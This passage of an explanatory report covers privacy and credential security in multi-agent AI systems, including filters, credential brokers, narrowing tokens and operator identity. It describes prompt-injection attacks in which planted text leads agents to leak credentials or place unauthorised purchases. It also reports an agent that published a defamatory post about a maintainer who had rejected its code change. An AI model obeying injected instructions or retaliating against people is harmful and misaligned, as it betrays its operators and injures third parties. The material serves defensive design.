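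Other models produced very different rates in the larger arrangements. Added agents received the fact in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as account numbers and email addresses (at most 3.7%), but it forwarded confidential strategy at a rate of 27.6% and internal notes at 36.4%. A firm that tested only whether its agents pass on card numbers could therefore miss that they pass on confidential strategy, such as the sale of a client's company.

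How often the fact spread also depended on the toolkit. In the hierarchy, it reached an added agent in 49.9% of scenarios with LangGraph and 24.7% with AutoGen, probably because AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact in each message, whereas LangGraph keeps shared information that later agents can read. When every added agent was at least two steps from the agent that first had the fact, one of them received it in 60.3% of LangGraph runs and 2.8% of AutoGen runs. An operator therefore can't work out its exposure from a diagram of which agents talk to which.

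In longer conversations, agents were most likely to disclose the fact when another agent asked them to confirm or repeat a particular value. They disclosed it in 25.9% of those turns and in at most 2.7% of any other kind of turn. At the law firm, the orchestrator might well answer a booking agent that asks it to confirm the client's name, so the system has to check replies as well as the first hand-over.

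### A filter that checks the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter, RECONS, that examines messages before they reach the next agent. It first looks for protected facts, using patterns for items such as card numbers, a program that recognises names, and a language model for facts in ordinary prose. It then checks whether the recipient may have each fact. If not, it replaces the fact with an encrypted number in the same format, a false name or a vaguer sentence, or deletes it.

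The researchers compared RECONS with blanket redaction, which removes every protected fact it detects, and with Presidio, an existing tool for finding personal data. They ran the comparison on 405 scenarios they hadn't used to develop the filter. These contained 34,581 appearances of protected facts that a filter should remove and 303 that it should keep.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
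|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list that ignores the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

With no filter, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures remained. This is a share of the facts already in the messages, not the share of runs in which agents leaked. The paper gives 0% for authorised disclosures with no filter, which must be an error or an unstated convention, because all of them would remain if nothing were removed.

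RECONS kept far more of the useful facts than blanket redaction did, although it leaked slightly more of the other facts. Checking the recipient explains little of this advantage, because a fixed list of permitted facts, the same for every agent, kept even more and leaked only 0.56 percentage points more (last row of the table). The comparison also rests on few cases, since only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained any fact that the filter should have kept.

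The recipient check does close one gap, which is unauthorised disclosure to added agents. In an earlier test on facts that the filter had detected and whose recipient it could identify, the fixed list let through 50 of 2,092 such disclosures, while the recipient check let through none. For the law firm, this gap matters when the booking agent may have the partner's name but the web-research agent may not.

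Of the 10,116 disclosures that RECONS failed to stop, 95.5% were facts the filter hadn't detected and so never checked against the recipient. Almost all the others appeared in places such as tool inputs and logs, where the filter couldn't tell which agent would read them. The filter missed 17.6% of names and similar details, but 55.7% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis, a legal strategy or the unannounced sale.

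### What labels can guarantee

If the orchestrator has read about the sale, FIDES restricts everything the orchestrator writes afterwards, including a paraphrase that RECONS would miss, because a label applies whether or not the system recognises the fact in a sentence. FIDES therefore restricts harmless messages too. This makes labels suitable for facts whose disclosure would do serious damage, as long as the system meets the conditions on which the guarantee depends.

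The system depends on correct labels, as SEAgent does, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that SPA does too. It also has to check every route by which data can leave an agent, so Zhou and colleagues require the whole application, including the developer's code around the agents, to run inside the checked language.

Even then, an outsider may learn things the guarantee doesn't cover. FIDES tracks the data an agent sends but not what its choice of actions reveals. Suppose the orchestrator contacts an interpreting agency only when a client is foreign, and sends only the dates. The agency learns that the client is foreign, although no message contained that fact. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every action visible to outsiders after an agent had read a secret. SPA covers some of these cases by giving each step the label of the condition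 that triggers it, which is one reason it rejects so many plans.

For the law firm, labels would work best on facts that come from a known source, such as the passport number in stored memory or the appointments in the calendar. The partner's typed request is harder to label because it mixes the dates with the client's name and the sale. A filter such as RECONS could check messages based on that request, but it would be least reliable on the sale. The form with separate fields would avoid much of this problem, especially without a field for the purpose of the trip.

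## Can an agent use a password or a server without knowing it?

The law firm's payment agent can pay without holding the card number, and its calendar agent can search the calendar without holding the password. A program outside the model, called a credential broker, keeps each secret and uses it when the agent requests a payment or a search. The agent must have no way to fetch the secret from the broker.

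Many agents can read the keys they use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that with many frameworks, developers are told to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that the agent's own process can read. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, note that such a key works for whoever has it, so an agent that can use the key can also give it away. It may do so by accident, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) shows in its study of skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Whatever a skill's code prints can end up in the model's context, so a leftover debugging line that prints the settings would expose every key in them to the model.

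### One request, step by step

Suppose the payment agent has to pay a hotel a deposit of €400. With a broker, the payment goes like this:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that names the action (pay), the payee and the sum. The request contains no card number.
2. The broker works out which agent is asking and for which task, and checks the request against the firm's policy.
3. If the policy allows the payment, the broker takes the card number from an encrypted store, or vault, and adds it to the request.
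4. The broker sends the completed request to the payment company.
5. When the reply arrives, the broker removes the card number and any other secret in it, such as a login token.
6. The agent receives the rest, perhaps "paid" and a reference number.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a working system of this type, a hosted service for long-running agents. The company's engineers first put everything in one container, an isolated environment for running software. The code that Claude wrote ran next to the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could have used the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

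The engineers then moved the credentials out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs. When Claude calls an outside tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to find the credential in a vault and calls the service itself. Even the harness, the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, never receives the credential. For code repositories, the system instead uses an access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and builds the token into the connection, so Claude can send changes without handling it. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is stored afterwards, and Git can keep one in an ordinary configuration file, so the vault is the clearer example of using a credential without knowing it.

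Some command-line programs won't run unless they find a key. For these, the sandbox can contain a meaningless placeholder, which a proxy at the edge of the network replaces with the real key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes this arrangement, and *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's hosted containers. In both, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in requests to approved destinations.

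Encryption complicates step 3. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that a proxy normally can't read an encrypted web request or add anything to it. An operator can give the agent a custom tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox. Otherwise, the agent's environment has to trust the proxy's certificate so that the proxy can decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the operator has to block or redirect those connections.

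There is less evidence on how well brokers withstand attack. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one product, Corvic Security Vault. Agent code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated destinations received no credentials. The researchers ran the test in their own account, on connectors they had configured, so it shows that the separation can work but not how often other operators implement it correctly. Jin and colleagues have a prototype and plan to test it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

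### Permissions that shrink at each hand-over

A payment agent that can use the broker to pay anyone any sum is nearly as dangerous as one that has the card, so the permission itself needs limits.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, proposes a new token for every task. Before the agent starts, the system works out its maximum permissions, which include only what the task's template, the authority of the person who started the task and the agent service's own permissions all allow. The token expires by the time the task ends. It works only with a cryptographic key that the harness keeps, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.

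Token exchange, a 2020 internet standard (RFC 8693), is one way to issue such tokens. A program sends a token to a token service and gets another one back. The new token can be limited to one service, one resource or a few actions, and it can record who is acting now and who acted earlier in the chain. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token grants less access than the old one, because that depends on the token service's policy. Without a strict policy, an operator may give every agent too much access, even if the tokens record who acted.

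Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, build the narrowing into the token. Anyone who has a macaroon can add a restriction to it without contacting the issuer, and nobody who receives it afterwards can take the restriction off. The issuer, here the firm's broker, has a secret key $k$ and computes a signature $s_0$ for a token named $\mathrm{id}$. Each added restriction $c_i$ produces a new signature from the previous one:

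$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathrm{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The orchestrator adds the restriction "hotel only", computes $s_1$ and passes on the token with only $s_1$. To remove the restriction, the payment agent would need $s_0$, which it never received. When the token comes back with a request, the broker recalculates the whole chain from $k$ and checks every restriction on the token.

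At the law firm, the permission to pay could shrink like this:

| Who has the permission | Payees | Maximum | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Any | The card's limit | When the firm cancels the card |
| Orchestrator | The rail company and the hotel | €900 for the trip | End of the day |
| Payment agent | The hotel | €400, in one payment | After ten minutes |

If the orchestrator has the permission $P$ and attaches the restrictions $R$, the payment agent gets $P \cap R$, which can never exceed $P$. The orchestrator can now create a payment agent without having the card number. Under Cai and colleagues' proposed registry, the orchestrator would still need permission to pay, but giving it a permission limited to €900 and two payees is much safer than giving it the card.

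Two details in the last row need more than a token. A macaroon with a €400 limit can be reused, so an agent could use it five times and spend €2,000 in ten minutes unless the broker keeps count or accepts each token only once. The second problem is with DPoP, a common standard for tying a token to a key. A DPoP signature covers the request's type and address but not its body, which is where a payment's payee and amount would usually be. Silverlock therefore has the harness freeze the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked.

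In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) notes that no major identity provider supports macaroons natively, and suggests applying the same principles through existing systems. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, one of those providers. Microsoft advises that every service an agent calls should recheck permissions instead of relying on the orchestrator. It also warns that permissions that look harmless individually can be risky together, as when one agent can reach mail, files and a code repository.

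The vault is still necessary when tokens are narrow. Anthropic decided against relying on narrow tokens alone because any limit assumes something about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

### Stand-ins for personal data

A broker can treat a passport number like a password if the sub-agent only has to pass it along. The sub-agent works with a stand-in, as with sealed variables, and the broker later replaces it with the real value. The type of stand-in determines how much the sub-agent can still do.

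| Stand-in | What the agent sees | What it can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "PASSPORT_1" | Put the number in the right box of a form | Notice that a digit is missing |
| Pseudonym | A made-up name for the partner | Write a natural email and keep two travellers apart | Find the partner's hotel loyalty account |
| Format-preserving encryption | A different number of the same length | Pass a form's length check and match records | Work out anything from the real digits |

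Placeholders reveal the least and are the easiest to reverse, since the broker only has to look for an exact label. Pseudonyms suit emails and other prose better, but they are harder to reverse. A broker that replaces "Anna Berg" with the partner's real name may miss "Ms Berg" if the model has written that instead, and the hotel may get a reservation for someone who doesn't exist. A pseudonym that stays the same from trip to trip also lets an agent build a travel history for one unnamed person.

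Format-preserving encryption turns a number of $n$ digits into another number of $n$ digits, using a secret key $k$:

$$E_k : \{0, \dots, 9\}^n \to \{0, \dots, 9\}^n$$

No two numbers share an encrypted form, so the broker can always recover the original. The American standards agency NIST published methods for this in 2016. With the same key and settings, a number always encrypts to the same result, so an agent can see that two bookings used the same card. The format may still cause trouble, because the last digit of a card number is a checksum, and an encrypted number has only about a one in ten chance of passing that check unless the software corrects the digit. Short numbers also get little protection. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so someone who can have values of their choice encrypted could list every code with its encrypted form.

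Like sealed variables, stand-ins fail when the agent has to reason about the hidden fact. Shifting every date by a week would preserve the length of the stay, but the web-research agent would find prices and free rooms for the wrong week. Pseudonymised data also remains personal data under EU law for the firm, which can reverse the substitution.

With a broker and stand-ins, the firm could reduce its access table from 13 entries to 10. The calendar agent would no longer need the password. The payment agent would no longer need the card number or the firm's name, since the broker can fill in the cardholder. It would hold none of the ten facts, although it would still see which hotel it was paying and how much. The booking agent would use a placeholder even on routes that require a passport.

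### Hiding servers and networks

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an isolated environment for agents that maintain code repositories. GitHub wanted these agents to have no secrets, so even the key for the language model is kept in a separate proxy. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. Because programming requires compilers and many other tools, GitHub lets the agent see the machine's files, but makes them read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones.

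The empty folders matter because an agent with read-only access can still read credentials. Anthropic lists files that commonly expose credentials this way, including settings files, cloud login files and private keys. The law firm's settings file would belong on that list.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with three similar agents. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the checks. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs an existing agent inside a sandbox, kept credentials where the agent couldn't directly reach them and had the most complete network filtering, but it still let someone register arbitrary tools or redirect a trusted tool to different code. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress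 proxy* describes a store that lets nobody read protected secrets back after saving them, but the proxy that controls outgoing secrets is off by default.

Agents can also use a server without having its address. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent sends its model requests to a fixed local name. A router outside the sandbox removes any credentials the agent supplied, adds the real ones and forwards the requests. The law firm could do the same with its file server, giving agents a tool called "documents" and keeping the address in the broker's settings. Hiding an address is weak protection by itself, because an agent with network access might find the server by trying addresses. The server still has to require a login, and the firewall has to block direct connections.

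An address in a system prompt isn't hidden either, because outsiders can often extract the prompt. The security organisation OWASP includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials and connection details out of it. A rule such as "never pay more than €400" can appear in the prompt to guide the agent, but the broker has to enforce it.

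### What a broker can't prevent

An agent that has no password can still be tricked into using the access the password gives. GitHub notes that an agent with no secrets could still flood a repository with pointless changes, so its agents can't change anything on GitHub directly while they run. They submit proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent has stopped, separate programs check whether each type of change is allowed, limit the number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

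Silverlock's worked example also removes permissions during a task. At first, a finance agent is allowed to read a payment report and two ledgers, open a support case with the payment company, and post a summary to colleagues. The report is confidential, so when the agent fetches it, the system withdraws the agent's access to the support desk before showing it the report. A note planted in a ledger later tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, and the attempt fails. The summary can contain only a status and totals, with no free text that could hide an account number. The design exists only on paper, and Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

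Narrowing a sub-agent's token doesn't help when the attacker's target is the agent above it. Kolhe describes a demonstration by the security group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user seeing the order. The assistant used its own access, so narrowing the research agent's token, which Kolhe argues would have blocked any purchase by that agent, would not have stopped the order. Kolhe also recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel no agent can reach, which would have been more useful here. The law firm has a milder version of the problem. If text on a hotel's page leads the booking agent to choose a more expensive room, the broker will still pay as long as the price is under the limit, because the hotel is an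 approved payee.

The broker also becomes the most valuable target in the system, because it can use every credential. GitHub's design depends on three privileged containers, which run the firewall, the model proxy and the gateway to outside tools. Docker's sandbox lets an operator store a reference to a password manager instead of the secret, but the host machine still looks up the value and caches it, so the host is still worth attacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandboxes through a shared service that, like a broker, made requests for them. The firm could limit the damage from a compromised broker by running one for payments and another for the calendar, each with its own vault.

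Careless configuration can undo the separation even if nobody breaks into the system. Anthropic's vaults have an "unrestricted" option, which replaces the placeholder with the real secret in requests to any host the network policy allows. If an attacker controls one of those hosts, a prompt injection only has to make the agent send the placeholder there, and the proxy will deliver the secret. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns about a similar mistake, in which an operator keeps a secret in a secrets manager but copies it into the agent's environment, where code the agent writes can read it.

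Secrets can also come back in replies, because a service that rejects a request may quote it in the error message, including the credential the broker added. Searching the reply for the password won't always catch it, since one common login method encodes the username and password together. Logs can also expose credentials, and for longer. GitHub records activity at every boundary so that it can investigate incidents, but it also lists logs among the places where a hijacked agent could look for credentials. The firm should keep the broker's logs out of the agents' reach and record what each agent did without storing the full text of every request.

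Malicious tools are harder to contain, because the operator installs them on purpose. Hu and colleagues sorted what such a tool could do into 13 behaviours, including copying the agent's memory, collecting and misusing credentials, deleting records and encrypting files. They found that language models could write these tools despite safety training. Existing scanners, including some made for agent tools, missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

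A broker keeps keys out of the settings file, where a tool could most easily steal them. But a tool that runs inside the agent's environment may be able to send its own requests to the broker, which may not be able to tell them from the agent's. GitHub's gateway starts tool servers in separate containers, so a malicious tool inherits much less from the agent's environment. The law firm could also give each tool a separate identity at the broker, so that a currency converter someone installed for the trip couldn't request a payment.

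## Does an agent need to know who its operator is, and whom may it tell?

A law firm's booking agent must be able to tell a partner's orders from an impostor's. A hotel may want to be sure that someone will answer for the agent if it reserves forty rooms by mistake. If the firm tries to solve both problems by telling the agent the firm's name, anyone who tricks the agent can learn it.

Knowing its operator's name is less necessary for an agent than it seems. Recognising the operator, knowing the operator's name and proving to outsiders that a responsible operator exists are separate abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. A lock that opens for valid key cards lets staff in without storing their names. A number plate shows other drivers that a car has a registered keeper without revealing who it is.

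### Recognising the operator without a name

A name is poor evidence of identity, because other people know it too. OpenClaw records basic information about the person who first sets it up and includes that profile in the model's context on every turn. Ash therefore probably had Chris Wendler's name in its context, but it still accepted an impostor. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority.

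A program outside the model can check the sender and give the agent only the result. The law firm could build this on OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one service with an account held at another:

1. The partner signs in to the firm's login service, which issues a signed token for her account.
2. Her app sends the token with each request.
3. A gateway in front of the agent checks the token's signature and expiry, and looks up what the account may do.
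4. The gateway removes the token and adds a marker, "this message is from the owner", in a field that senders can't write to.
5. The agent receives the request and the marker, with no name attached.

Someone who opens a new chat under the partner's name gets no marker, however convincing their story is. The gateway can also record which account gave each order, so the firm can later find out who sent the agent to Lisbon, even though the agent couldn't tell them.

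A message that imitates the marker in its text might still mislead a model, so the gateway should strip out imitations, and a tool that does something serious, such as deleting files, should check the marker directly instead of relying on the model. The marker also confirms only which account sent a message. It can't show that the partner is the one holding her phone, or that a document she forwards is free of planted instructions.

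Many operators give the agent their own password as a shortcut. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that other services then can't tell the agent's actions from the person's, so nobody can establish afterwards who did what. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to its operator's identity. The operator's login system can store that link where the agent can't see it.

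Agents from different organisations also need to check each other's identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), one of the main proposals for such checks, gives the example of a hospital's agent that submits a claim to an insurer's agent, where an impostor could file false claims in the hospital's name. Passing the check shouldn't by itself determine what an agent may do. According to the review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of each later request.

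### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Willison (2026) reports that the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In the post, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent called Shambaugh insecure and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom".

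When an AI agent published an attack on Shambaugh, he didn't know whom to ask to stop it. His own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an agent "of unknown ownership". The operator contacted him in mid-February but didn't give a name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He apologised and claimed that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. That claim is hard to check without knowing who he is.

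The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This sensibly protected his files and passwords, but it also left Shambaugh with little he could use to trace the agent back to its operator.

Readers who find errors or misconduct in an AI scientist's papers similarly have no clear way to reach the responsible operator, which is partly why *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI scientists. One AI system, Project Rachel, published more than a dozen papers and was invited to review someone else's work.

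### Why an operator may want to stay unnamed

The law firm has a good commercial reason to keep its name from the sites its agents visit. If the firm is known for handling company sales, a request in its name for a hotel near the client's head office could reveal the deal, even if no one books a room.

A whistleblower who uses an agent to gather evidence and send it to a journalist has more to lose, because an agent that identifies her to every service leaves a trail her employer might find. Naming operators also helps attackers, who learn whose display name to copy and whose agent might hold valuable secrets. Some operators also fear the public. One commenter on Hacker News had seen internet mobs at work and sympathised with the matplotlib operator's wish to stay hidden, though another thought the wish showed bad character.

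Most of these are reasons to keep the operator's name from hotels, websites and strangers. They are compatible with letting a court find the operator after the agent has harmed someone. The whistleblower is the difficult case, because she may be hiding from the state.

Four kinds of proposal would let an agent prove something about its operator to an outsider. The comparison below applies each to the law firm and a hotel.

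| Proposal | What the hotel can check | What the hotel learns about the operator | Who can find the operator's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the AI system | Which agent it is dealing with | Nothing, unless the identifier includes it | The company that runs the model, through its customer accounts |
| Authenticated delegation | That a particular user authorised the agent, and for what | The user's identity | The hotel |
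| Selective disclosure | One stated fact, such as "registered business" | Only that fact | Nobody, if the operator refuses to give it |
| Split registry | That a verified person or organisation is behind the agent | Nothing more | A legal authority that compels two agencies |

### Identifiers for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would work much like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the aircraft's maintenance history. It would contain a unique string and attributes such as the model's documentation, past incidents, the system prompt, or the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

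The hotel can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, its claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures and existing standards for attaching data to content could establish all this. The hotel must also trust the author, and even a genuine ID can contain mistakes.

Chan and colleagues imagine a fraudster whose agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls, possibly through different AI companies. Each sub-agent gives the telephone service an ID that links back to the original agent. The police follow the links and, perhaps with a warrant, get the fraudster's details from the AI companies. The researchers admit that the police might also identify the fraudster through internet providers, but more slowly.

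The links that expose the fraudster would also expose the law firm. A hotel and a rail company that compared records could see that their bookings came from the same orchestrator. Services could also use a long-lived ID to track an agent, as they track people with cookies. If the ID included the system prompt, it would contain the firm's name. Chan and colleagues say that some attributes may be suitable only for certain readers. For example, only the authorities might see who the user is.

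The researchers recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and they think agents without IDs should still be able to use services, perhaps at a slower rate. Their scheme relies on the company that runs the AI system to issue the ID, and they leave open how people who run their own agents, such as MJ Rathbun's operator, would get one. A site could demand IDs from any account that fails a test of whether it is human, but capable agents may pass such tests.

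### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They extend OpenID Connect with three signed tokens. A user token describes the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent token describes the agent, including its limitations if necessary. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

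Telling outsiders about an agent's limits can prevent harm. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and misses a specialist's recorded assessment. If the portal had been notified of this limit, it could have prompted a person to watch the recording.

The design has two drawbacks for an operator that wants to reveal little. A merchant that receives the user token can use it to get more information about the user from the login provider. The delegation token may also include a summary of the agent's goal, so that the outside service can direct the agent to the right place. At the law firm, that summary could easily be "trip to discuss the sale".

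Kolhe writes that with ordinary access tokens, by the third hand-over in a chain of agents, nothing cryptographic connects an action to the person who started the task. A token that records every hand-over would solve this, but a hotel that could read the record would learn how the firm's agents are organised. The firm could keep the full chain in its own logs and show the hotel only that the booking had valid authorisation.

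### Proving one fact at a time

South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as a more private alternative. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains how these work. An issuer, such as a business register, signs a statement about someone. The holder keeps it and can prove one part of it to a verifier, for instance that she is at least 18, without showing her date of birth. The verifier checks the issuer's signature using a public key from a registry. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method for proving a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, let the holder show that a credential hasn't expired while hiding everything else in it.

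When asking a hotel for business rates, the web-research agent could prove that it acts for a registered business without revealing which one. The booking agent gains less from this, since the hotel eventually needs a guest's name.

Small disclosures can still add up. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls what an agent's records show in one area, or domain, its partial identity, and defines its total identity as all of these together:

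$$\mathrm{identity}^{X} = \bigcup_{d \in D} \{(d,\ \mathrm{parIdent}^{X}_{d})\}$$

Here $X$ is the agent and $D$ is the set of domains in which it has an identity. If the hotel knows that the agent acts for a law firm, the rail company knows where the trip begins, and both can see that they dealt with the same agent, they can combine what they know. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, notes that zero-knowledge proofs can also prevent this linking by making each proof look unrelated to the last. These proofs can't show whether an attacker has manipulated the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked booking agent would pass the same check.

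Selective disclosure would have done little for Shambaugh, since MJ Rathbun's operator could have disclosed nothing. A website could refuse agents that prove nothing about their operators, but proof that the operator was a "verified adult" wouldn't have told Shambaugh whom to contact.

### A registry that can reveal the name

China has built a national system that keeps the operator's name from everyone an agent deals with but lets the authorities recover it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it splits the information between two government bodies. For an individual operator, it works like this:

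1. The operator proves her identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, including a face check.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for her, without her name.
3. The Center links the number to her agent's public key and issues a credential that says the agent is "bound to a verified principal".
4. The agent uses the credential to prove this to any service that asks, and the service keeps a record of the proof.

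If the agent harms someone, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to say whose it is. Neither body can identify the operator alone, because the Center never learns the name and the ministry never learns about the agent.

The researchers argue that the law can provide a remedy only if a harmful act can be reliably traced to a definite person or organisation. Public records, reputation and safeguards are useful, but none gives a victim someone to sue. The matplotlib case fits this argument, since the attack was public and the agent's reputation suffered, yet its operator remained unknown. Tracing may still lead to the wrong person, because someone could pay a stranger to register an agent. The researchers accept that checking identity only once makes this easier.

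Institutional rules rather than cryptography keep the two halves separate, so a state that compels both bodies can identify anyone. In an alternative design, at least $k$ of $n$ independent parties would have to cooperate to compute the name. He and colleagues concede that this design protects better against abuse, but argue that it is harder to run and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway.

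They argue that whether such a registry is acceptable depends on whom the operator has more reason to fear. A small business worried about being exploited by platforms benefits from it, but a whistleblower who fears the government does not. They advise against deploying this kind of system where no court can restrain the state, and they decline to say whether this is true of China.

People who work for the organisations behind the system wrote this preprint before a launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and it contains no measurements from real use. The paper claims that no agent can bypass the identity layer, but registration is voluntary and services may accept agents without proof. An operator like MJ Rathbun's could avoid registering unless the sites his agent used required it.

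Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its key, so a trace leads to the operator but can't show which agent acted. The law firm would need its own logs to work out whether the booking agent or the payment agent had made a mistake.

### Standards still in progress

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began work on agent identity with a consultation that ran from February to April 2026. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do. They ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. This matters for privacy because a permanent identity is much easier to follow from one service to another.

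The project focuses on agents inside businesses, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. Its first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help the law firm manage its own assistant but would not have helped Shambaugh. NIST describes consumer agents as the harder problem, because a business can't control their identities and may not be able to distinguish them from people.

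The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, advised NIST in March in response to a separate request. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) asks who authorised an agent, on whose behalf, and whether anyone can verify this. The full submission (OpenID Foundation, 2026) attributes many of the risks to poor management of trust, such as improvised lists of approved agents and weak ways of withdrawing approval. The foundation wants a shared system that can trace actions to accountable parties. Such a system could reveal the party to everyone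 or only to an investigator, and that choice matters more to the law firm than the format of the token.

### What an agent may say when someone asks

An outsider can also ask the agent whom it works for. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lets Claude decline to reveal its system prompt, or which model a product uses, when an operator wants this kept private. But Claude should not actively deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the details of a developer's instructions are confidential by default, and the model should refuse to reveal them but not lie about them.

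Under rules like these, the firm's agent could say "I can't tell you whom I act for", but not "I don't act for anyone". It would also have to give the same refusal to every guess. If it answered "no" to wrong guesses and "I can't say" to the right one, an outsider could identify the firm by going through a list of names. An agent that has only the owner marker avoids this problem because it can truthfully say "I don't know".

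Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty protects people, so it may not apply when the booking agent fills in a form that only the hotel's software reads. The Act doesn't require the agent to name the firm. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but this didn't help him identify its operator.

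Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally require an organisation that collects personal data to tell the people concerned who it is. If the law firm's agents compiled notes on the client's employees, this duty could apply to the firm, although Article 14 has an exception for information covered by professional secrecy. The firm can give any required notice itself, so even this duty doesn't oblige it to put its name in an agent's context.

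## Can agents work out what they were not told?

An agent working for a law firm may infer a client's name even if it was never told. The firm can't delete an inferred fact. It can only limit the clues it gives the agent, so it needs some idea of how many would reveal the name.

### How few clues it takes

Information theory measures clues in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so a clue that fits one candidate in $n$ gives $\log_2 n$ bits. If the client is one of 32,768 companies in the country, identifying it takes 15 bits, since $32{,}768 = 2^{15}$.

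The agents come across three clues while planning the trip. The hotel search reveals the city, a ticket to a trade fair suggests the client's trade, and the size of the meeting room suggests roughly how big the company is.

| Clue | Companies that fit | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 in 64 | 6 | 512 |
| Trade | 1 in 32 | 5 | 16 |
| Size band | 1 in 8 | 3 | 2 |

The city alone leaves 512 possible companies, so the company is still fairly well hidden. All three clues together supply 14 bits, which leaves $2^{15-14} = 2$ companies. Any yes-or-no fact that separates those two, such as whether the company has a founder near retirement, identifies the company.

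The bits add up this simply only if the clues are independent, meaning that the trade is as common in this city as elsewhere and the size band is as common among the companies that remain. If the clues are correlated, each one counts only for what it adds to the clues before it:

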